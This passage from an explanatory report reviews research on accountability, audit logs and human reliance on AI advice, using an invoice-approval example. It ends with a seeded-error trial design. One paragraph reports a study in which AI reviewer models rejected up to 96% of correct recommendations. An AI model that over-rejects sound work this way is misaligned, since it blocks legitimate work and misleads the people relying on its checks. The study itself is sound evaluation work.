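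The word on the screen made no difference. Students taught that they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students taught that they could verify. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

Adding a second person did not help either, although the researchers had told both members of each pair to monitor the system. The second member also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, much like a second approver who has other work to do. Companies often require two signatures for large payments, and this result is a reason to give the second signatory a specific check, such as comparing the account with last month's, instead of a second review of the same recommendation.

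*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in hiring. Participants used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Before they started, some read general information about the system, others read that it could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors increased checking, but the statement about responsibility did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more chose more suitable applicants.

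This only appears to contradict the result from 2000, because being responsible for a decision is different from expecting to explain it to someone, a distinction Wilkins also draws. A statement of responsibility doesn't create an audience or indicate what might be wrong, whereas a warning about errors gives people something to look for. A named approval that nobody follows up on resembles the statement that failed in the hiring experiment, while a notice that a colleague will ask how the clerk verified the account is closer to the accountability that worked with students.

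The easiest way for the company to apply these studies is to show clerks a few real errors that the assistant has made, such as a screen reading "Supplier verified" beside an account that belonged to a fraudster. This would fit into a short training session, and there is better evidence for it than for a permanent reminder to be careful.

### Smaller studies of accountability

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

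Four groups of equal size would have had only 13 students each, and finding no difference in groups that small is weak evidence that accountability removed it. People also have frequent reason to suspect an aid that is wrong in four cases out of ten, whereas an invoice assistant is probably right well over 99% of the time. Accountability may help people deal with advice they already distrust without helping them notice a rare error in advice they trust.

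In a thesis, Wilkins tested whether accountability affects behavior when no researcher is in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their play, and the others learned that nobody was collecting data. Resource sharing and both players' scores differed significantly between the groups. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which probably describes the same experiment, reports that accountable participants shared more with the AI and took more time.

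An expected interview can therefore change behaviour even when nobody is watching. This is useful for office work, but the comparison group had unusual freedom, since few employees are ever told that their company records nothing. The game also had no wrong advice to catch, and more cooperation with an AI would hurt a company when the AI has the wrong account number. Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long such effects last, and none of the experiments here shows this.

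### Following an algorithm because it is easy to defend

Accountable people may also follow an algorithm because its advice looks objective. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Participants then saw a second estimate, from either a website's algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their own. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a loan application. The researchers treated the loan application as the more accountable task because someone else would examine the figure.

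They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 300,000 euros, sees advice of 340,000 and settles on 330,000, the weight is 30,000/40,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

When participants saw no accuracy rate for the adviser, they gave the algorithm more weight when assessing the loan application than when deciding whether to sell. Showing a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on the human adviser in both tasks. It also increased reliance on the algorithm in the selling decision, but had less effect on reliance on the algorithm in the loan task. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that accountable people pay more attention to the errors that an imperfect rate implies. In another experiment,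 people aiming to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people aiming to be accurate did.

The clerk's safest explanation to a manager who trusts the assistant may be "the assistant recommended it." Displaying how often the assistant is wrong might make that explanation less attractive. Accountability can also reduce reliance on AI, as in Almog's hiring experiment, where workers followed an AI less when evaluators could see that they were relying on it.

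The house experiment measured reliance, and relying more on a good estimate is sensible, so the result does not show that accountability made decisions worse. The two tasks also differ in other ways. For example, someone applying for a loan may want the house to look valuable. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that accountable people will be more sceptical of AI.

### Pay and feedback with a language model

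Most of the aids in these experiments gave short instructions or numbers, but people now often consult chatbots that give fluent answers to almost anything. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their participants solved puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly.

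In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that these people rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. The share of correct answers rose in every situation:

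| Puzzle | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Tetlock and Mellers point out that people under pressure may just change how much evidence they need before raising an alarm, which trades one kind of error for another. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at accepting the chatbot's right answers as well as rejecting its wrong ones, so they did more than become generally suspicious.

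However, pay and feedback also raised scores by about 22 percentage points when there was no chatbot, which is more than the gain of about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people trying harder at the puzzles rather than being more alert to the AI's mistakes. Even with pay and feedback, people scored 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none, though this comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

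The experiment also did not test logging. The researchers neither asked participants to justify their answers nor compared people who knew about a record with people who did not. Participants had money at stake on every puzzle and found out at once when the chatbot had misled them. The invoice clerk gets no bonus for a correct approval and learns about a fraud a week later, if at all. A notice that the company logs approvals does not give the clerk a bonus or quicker feedback.

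Since the participants received pay and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. *Bias in the Loop*, the study of emissions figures, found no meaningful effect from a bonus alone, which suggests that feedback may have mattered more. This is only a guess, because the tasks were very different, but a company could act on it by telling clerks the same afternoon which payments failed a later check and what they would have needed to look at.

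People also correct wrong AI advice less often when they are short of time. In pooled data from their three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time and corrected it about 20% of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, they corrected it only 6% of the time. A company that wants its clerks to feel answerable for two hundred approvals a day also has to give them time to check each one.

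### A trial that separates blame from monitoring

Accountability in these experiments usually combines several things. People expect someone to examine their work, they may be blamed for mistakes, and they may or may not be able to challenge the advice. A company needs to know which of these changes behaviour, because logging approvals is much easier than changing who is blamed for them.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) have registered a trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, that tries to separate the effects of trust and accountability. Participants forecast product demand with or without an AI tool. The first experiment varies what they learn about the tool's development and reliability, and whether the participant or a separate analytics team is responsible for its errors. The second divides accountability into liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether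 anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output).

"Auditability" here concerns the participant's performance rather than the evidence a system leaves, so this part of the trial most closely resembles showing a recording notice on the clerk's screen. If monitoring alone changed how people used the advice, companies would have a reason to show the notice even without new penalties. The notice would probably achieve little if only liability mattered, unless clerks expected consequences.

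Each experiment is planned to have about 400 participants in five groups of about 80. Comparing two groups of that size gives the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. The peer comparisons that health workers received had an average effect less than a fifth as large, so the trial could easily miss a small but useful effect of monitoring.

The researchers will measure how much weight people give the AI's advice and how accurate their forecasts are. Accuracy is more informative for a company because, if the tool usually forecasts better than people do, participants who rely on it less for fear of blame will make worse forecasts. The registry lists the trial as running until December 2027 and shows no results yet.

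## When visible records make decisions worse

People who know that a decision is on record want to get it right, but they also want to be able to defend it if it goes wrong. Usually one choice serves both purposes. When it doesn't, some people will make a defensive decision, choosing the option that is easiest to justify over the one they think is best. A clerk who is nearly certain that a payment is sound might still hold it and call to check, because they won't be fired for being careful. Another clerk might pay an invoice despite real doubts, because they can later say that the assistant recommended it.

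The direction of the push depends on what the reader of the record is likely to criticise. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, gives a simple model. Suppose a person's own answer is right with probability p, and an AI offers a different answer that is right with probability κ (kappa). Someone who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is below κ. If an evaluator can see how often people switch and marks them down for it, they switch only when

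p < κ − λ

where λ (lambda) is the expected penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. If the AI is right 85% of the time and λ is 0.2, the threshold falls to 65%. Someone who is 75% sure of their own answer then keeps it, although the AI's answer is more likely to be right. If the evaluator instead blames people for departing from the AI, λ is negative. At −0.1 the threshold rises to 95%, and someone who is 90% sure gives way to an AI that is right 85% of the time. In this model, a penalty in either direction lowers the accuracy of people who were already using the AI well.

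### Workers who used AI less when an evaluator could see it

Almog tested this on 450 American freelancers, hired in July 2025 through the online marketplace Upwork for what looked like an ordinary job. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. After answering, the worker saw an AI's answer and, if the two differed, could switch to it. All the workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be offered it again at double the pay, chosen with the help of scores from a human resources (HR) specialist.

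Workers knew what the HR specialist would see, which differed across three conditions. In the private condition, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were right. In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third condition was the same as the public one, except that workers also learned that the specialist had been assured of every candidate's good track record. In all three, workers knew that the specialist had been told to score them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

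The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them:

| Measure | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The drops in switching and final accuracy were significant at the 1% level. The small difference in first answers was not significant, although workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on them.

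Workers whose AI use was visible to an evaluator switched to the AI's answer less often, but they didn't get better at spotting its mistakes. When they followed the AI, they were right as often as the private group, and when they kept their own answer, they were right less often. Almog also cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's results at random, which cut that group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. Workers whose AI use was visible gained 20.3 points, so visibility reduced the gain about as much as cancelling switches at random did.

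Almog expected the reassurance about track records to soften the effect, but it made no difference. Some workers said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

The workers had good reason to expect a penalty for using AI, because they penalised it when they evaluated others. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 to score 20 profiles of other returning workers. They could earn more by giving high scores to people who then did well, so they had an incentive to judge accuracy alone. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, but an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant effect of AI use, 69 penalised it.

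The penalty may be partly rational, because if two workers both finish with 80% of answers right, the one who switched less probably got more right unaided. But in Almog's model, a worker who expects a penalty of 0.36 has a threshold of 49%, so they would keep an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right rather than switch to one that is 85% likely to be right.

Almog also investigated what the workers feared. They could choose one compliment to appear in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also report their AI use, the share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. But the instructions had told these workers that heavy AI use might worry future employers, so they may have been responding partly to that suggestion.

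Being observed can change how people use AI even when no job depends on it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave 220 people the same kind of task, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy and chance. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards, and half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. That half used the AI 4.5 points less and were 2.7 points less accurate. Participants from ethnic minorities reacted more strongly, but the later Upwork experiment found no such difference.

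### What depends on the AI being right

Almog's workers would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer, so almost any pressure to depart from it was going to lower their scores. With a worse AI, the same pressure could have helped. The effect depends on who is right more often when the person and the AI disagree, and the AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that. An invoice assistant might be right about 99.9% of payments and still be wrong about half of those that an experienced clerk questions.

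*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Pressure to override less would improve decisions by most of these judges but worsen those by the best ones.

Accuracy is also too simple a measure for payments, because a fraud costs far more than a delay. Suppose the invoice company makes 50,000 payments a year, and one of them is a fraud of 18,400 euros. If a clerk who wants to look independent holds 20 extra payments at random, the company saves an expected 7 euros or so and pays about 20 suppliers late. Now suppose that 250 of the payments, including the fraud, follow a change of bank details. Holding 20 of those saves an expected 1,470 euros or so. Extra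 caution saves much more when clerks direct it at the riskier payments, which is the kind of selectivity that Almog's workers failed to develop.

A manager's dashboard should therefore leave out how often each clerk agrees with the assistant, because a clerk can raise or lower that figure to suit the manager without looking at a single account number. The measure suggested earlier, the share of changed accounts with a recorded phone call, is harder to improve without doing the work.

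### When disagreeing with the AI is hard to defend

Radiologists face a different audience. If a patient sues, a jury may learn what the AI found on the scan and that the doctor disagreed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Bernstein and his colleagues randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

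| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of this difference is reasonable, because a doctor who dismissed a correct warning has more to explain than one who never received a warning. But juries see a one-sided sample of disagreements, since nobody sues when a radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm and spares the patient unnecessary tests. A stored AI finding can therefore do a lot of damage to a doctor who wrongly disagreed, while doctors who were right to disagree rarely get credit.

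The safest response for the doctor is to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and needless follow-up. This is a prediction about doctors, since the experiment measured only what mock jurors thought. However, *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images.

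*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examined a choice of treatment rather than the missed diagnosis that Bernstein's jurors judged. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely on medical experts, while American courts use juries.

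A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice. Grouping the average ratings by the dose that the patient received separates these two influences:

| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Other dose, AI agreed | Other dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
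| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The German physicians gave the AI most weight when the doctor had departed from standard care. They judged an unusual dose as reasonable as the standard one if the AI had recommended it, but much less reasonable if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. Among the German adults, the AI's agreement made a significant difference only for the standard dose.

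Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer first ran this experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and the American results match theirs. These ratings suggest that doctors who want to avoid blame would usually do better to follow AI, even against their own judgement, whereas some legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following it. The differences are modest, though, and every participant judged a short written story without hearing evidence from either side.

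### Judges who can point to a recommendation

A recommendation can also change decisions by giving people someone else to blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, which judges made over the phone within a few minutes. A scoring system already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring method didn't change, so most judges received a recommendation but no new information.

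Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the change for high-risk defendants. The law also required court staff to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some of this rise may reflect new information. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. She put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

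Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a released defendant's crime if the state recommended the release. Suppose a judge counts that blame as 10 and the expected downside of setting money bail as 1. The judge then releases only defendants whose risk is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5, the limit rises to 20%, and the judge releases many more people without changing any estimate of their risk.

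Someone who departs from a recommendation can be blamed if the outcome is bad. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

Albright did not measure blame directly, and other explanations are possible. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words were enough, and some may have wanted to respect the new law. The abstract published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, mentions only changes in the cost of certain decisions, not liability. The legislature also wanted more releases, so the study does not show that judges' decisions became worse. It does show that a recommendation can substantially change people's decisions while giving them little new information.

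Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied how public scrutiny affects judges' use of algorithmic advice. Their data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. An algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants. Just before the election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the advice to detain, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

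The timing makes it hard to say why the judges changed. As Almog points out, an election increases both public attention and what a judge stands to lose. A judge who wants to look tough on crime might jail more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The study is therefore better evidence about fear of losing an election than about records. A company that starts logging approvals makes its clerks' decisions more visible without adding the risk of losing an election.

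Even so, the judges moved towards the algorithm, while the freelancers moved away from it. Voters were likely to punish the judges for a lenient decision that ended in a crime, and the freelancers expected an evaluator to look down on dependence. A company can roughly predict how its own staff will react by asking which complaint they most expect. If the invoice company's managers open a record only after a loss, clerks will probably hold every payment that carries a warning, however weak. If managers mainly complain about late payments, clerks will probably follow the assistant.

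### Blame for things the user could not control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to a machine can take the blame for an accident they had limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

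Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank that remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

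A complete log of the operators' actions would have supported the newspapers' version, because the operators did shut off the pumps. Similarly, "A. Brandt approved" is true of the fraudulent invoice but records only the clerk's part in it. But Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so these cases cannot show how often this happens.

Experiments suggest that people commonly blame a human operator for outcomes the operator could not reasonably avoid. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. Participants also rated whether the driver could have taken control in time. They put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid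 the crash.

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied pairs of participants in which one person used an automated system and the other watched. Observers tended to overrate how much the user had contributed to the outcome. A supervisor reading a log is also an observer, and is likely to make the same mistake if the log records many details about the user and few about the software.

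However, people do not always single out the human. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a person or a machine broke a norm. Participants blamed whichever had broken it, and blamed humans and machines about equally. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This suggests that readers of a record will blame the clerk less if they can see what the assistant did wrong.

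### What a record must contain to protect the user

Good records can also protect people, as the copy of the screen does for the clerk who paid the fraudulent invoice. Clerks who know that the record contains evidence in their favour have less reason to make defensive decisions. A log that has only names, times and outcomes doesn't give them this reassurance.

The best-supported addition to the record is the user's own judgement from before they saw the AI's advice. In a follow-up experiment by the same group, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it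 once without the AI and again with it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but the second made it clear that the AI's warning had prompted another look.

The experiment cannot separate the benefit of reading twice from the benefit of reading first without help. AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. The invoice clerk's situation is closer to this case, because the clerk's assistant flagged nothing.

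Recording a first judgement can protect people from a jury, but it could also make them avoid good advice in front of a manager. Almog's workers gave their answer before seeing the AI's, which let the evaluator count exactly how often they switched. The company can reduce this risk by keeping first judgements out of appraisals, as with approval times, and it would need to ask for them only on payments with a warning sign.

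The record should include the AI's error rates as the company knew them when the user acted. In Bernstein's experiment, such figures made participants more lenient towards the radiologist. If a clerk approved a payment that the assistant had passed, the record should show the share of passed payments that later turn out to be bad, and if the clerk ignored an alert, it should show the share of alerts that are false. If 95 out of 100 alerts about changed accounts had been false, ignoring the next one would look much less careless, and the manager would have a reason to improve the alerts.

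Records also need to show who chose the words "Supplier verified", who set the workload, and who decided that no system would enforce the rule about phone calls, along with when they made those decisions. The log of a single payment rarely includes them because people made them months earlier. If each payment linked to the version of the screen and the rules in force, with the name of whoever approved them, an investigator could examine those decisions as well as the clerk's. Elish found this kind of information missing from the public accounts of Three Mile Island.

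Finally, the record should include the cases that went well. Suppose a clerk overrode the assistant 40 times in a year, caught three frauds and once released a payment that the assistant had rightly stopped. An investigator who sees only that mistake will think the clerk has poor judgement. The company should therefore keep correct overrides, along with their outcomes, for as long as it keeps mistaken ones.

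Only the first judgement and the error rates have experimental support, which comes from mock jurors in medical cases. The rest follows from how blame seems to work. A record also shouldn't protect everyone. If the screen had shown a clear warning and the clerk had had time to act on it, the same entries would rightly count against the clerk.

### AI use that stays off the record

Monitoring might also lead people to use AI where their employer can't see it. A clerk who worries about looking dependent on the company's assistant could paste an invoice into a private chatbot and enter its answer as their own first judgement. The record would then wrongly show that the clerk had worked independently, and the supplier's data would have left the company.

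Surveys are a weak guide to how many people hide their AI use from an employer, because those people may also hide it from a researcher. Almog cites Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), who found that people under-reported their AI use in a university survey to make a good impression, and experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) that found a social penalty for using AI at work. These studies show a motive for hiding AI use, but they don't show that anyone switched to an unrecorded tool.

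Some evidence comes from what people do. Almog asked the workers in the two public groups whether they wanted the feedback on their Upwork profiles to mention their AI use, and about 30% asked to have the mention removed. Their choice affected what future employers would see, but they had already finished the job, so they were hiding past AI use rather than moving it elsewhere. Almog also cites Houeix (2025), who found that taxi businesses in Senegal were slower to adopt digital payments because the payments made data visible to others. This is a clear case of people avoiding a tool because it leaves a trace, although it doesn't involve AI.

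None of this research measured whether people turn to a private AI once the official one is monitored. Almog's experiments provided only one AI, and it recorded every switch, so the results show people giving up useful advice rather than getting it elsewhere. Office workers can open another chatbot in a browser tab or on a phone, so some of the apparent fall in AI use could be people hiding it. If overrides rise after the invoice company puts up a recording notice, that is already an ambiguous sign of better checking, and it could also mean that clerks are consulting a different AI.

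## Testing the effect in one's own organisation

To find out whether a recording notice makes clerks catch more errors, a company needs a comparison group and recommendations whose correctness it already knows. Real frauds are too rare to provide enough cases, so the company has to plant most of the known errors itself.

### Setting up the trial

The company should begin by naming a behaviour it can measure, such as clerks holding any payment to a changed account until someone has phoned a number already on file. "Check more carefully" is too vague. The company then picks one of the devices described earlier, such as a notice that a colleague will ask how the clerk checked the account. If it introduces a new approval card at the same time, it won't know which of the two worked. Before the trial starts, it should write down the main measure, the smallest improvement worth having and the length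 of the trial, so that nobody can choose the most flattering result afterwards.

A random draw should decide who gets the notice. Clerks at neighbouring desks will talk about it, so randomising whole teams is usually better than randomising individuals.

A company that plans to introduce the notice everywhere can stagger the start instead. In this design, called a stepped wedge trial, every team begins without the notice and the teams then receive it in random order, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a workplace example that assigned 11 contact centres to five starting sequences. Because more teams have the notice in later months, any other improvement over the year, such as a better version of the assistant, can look like an effect of the notice.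 The analysis has to allow for this, for instance by comparing teams within the same month. Staats and colleagues used the staggered introduction of the hand-washing badges to separate their effect from general trends in hygiene.

Staggering makes it harder to see whether an effect fades, because no comparison group remains once the last team has started. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, the design is valid mainly when a phased introduction would happen anyway. A company that mostly wants to know whether the notice works should have some teams go without it for the whole test. Six months is a reasonable minimum and a year is better, since the hand-washing gains began to decline only after the 20th month.

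### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations before the notice appears and 1,000 afterwards, and 50 are wrong each time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19 of 950 (2%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 34% | 17% |

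The override rate has quadrupled, and a manager might report that clerks are now four times as vigilant. In fact they catch ten more errors and reject 76 more good recommendations. If a missed error costs M and a wrongly rejected recommendation costs R, the change pays only when

10 × M > 76 × R, or M > 7.6 × R.

If holding up a sound payment costs 15 euros in staff time and annoyance, a missed error has to cost more than 114 euros on average for the holds to be worthwhile. A fraudulent invoice easily costs more than that, but an expense claim filed under the wrong heading probably doesn't.

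A much worse result could produce the same override rate. Clerks who still caught only 10 errors but rejected 105 good recommendations would also have a rate of 11.5%. Clerks who caught 20 errors without rejecting any more good recommendations would raise the rate only to 3.9%, and a manager watching the dashboard might conclude that the notice had failed.

The break-even point also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 5 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and clerks rejected recommendations at the rates in the table, the notice would lead them to catch one more error but also reject about 80 more good recommendations. A trial should report the rejection rates for wrong and good recommendations separately, so that the company can combine them with the assistant's real error rate, which will be much lower than the rate among the test cases.

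### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why clerks might reject more of the wrong recommendations: they have become better at telling wrong from correct, or they have become readier to reject any recommendation. The theory assumes that each recommendation arouses some suspicion in the clerk, and that wrong ones arouse more on average, though the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision threshold, or criterion (c), is how much suspicion it takes before the clerk rejects. A notice that makes clerks open the supplier file may increase sensitivity, because a forged account then looks more suspicious than a genuine one, while a notice that only makes them nervous lowers the threshold.

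Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In the invoice case, H is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk rejects, and F is the share of right recommendations that the clerk rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The formulas assume that the clerk's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations.

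| | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.84 | −2.05 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| After | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

The clerks caught more errors because they needed less suspicion to reject a recommendation, not because they got better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. They may have got slightly worse at that, since they rejected 95 good recommendations in catching 20 errors and would have rejected about 68 if their sensitivity had not changed. With only 50 wrong recommendations in each period, though, the drop could be chance.

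Benk and Miller's experiment shows that such a shift can fail to show up in ordinary measures. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations or tools for exploring alternatives, and a fifth group had the tools but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But the groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. The group with only the tools showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were just as prone to the shift.

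The study is useful here because its five designs led to different kinds of mistake, yet a company that compared only accuracy would have called them equivalent. However, the study did not test accountability, and its threshold concerns answering "yes" to a puzzle rather than rejecting advice.

According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the best threshold depends on the costs M and R and on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Under this model, people should lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate and towards rejecting it when they are.

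A company that uses an AI system to review payments should test it in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail the models saw about how each one had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the level of detail. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checking and 96% when it saw a detailed one, a problem that a test made up only of errors would have missed.

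### How many seeded errors the trial needs

Suppose clerks now catch 20% of seeded errors and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3,

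n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290 seeded errors per group.

This assumes that every seeded error is an independent test, but a careful clerk will catch more of them than a careless one. Multiplying the number of seeded errors per group by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, corrects for this. Here m is the number of seeded errors per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same person. With 20 seeded errors per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The company then needs about 570 seeded errors per group, or 29 people.

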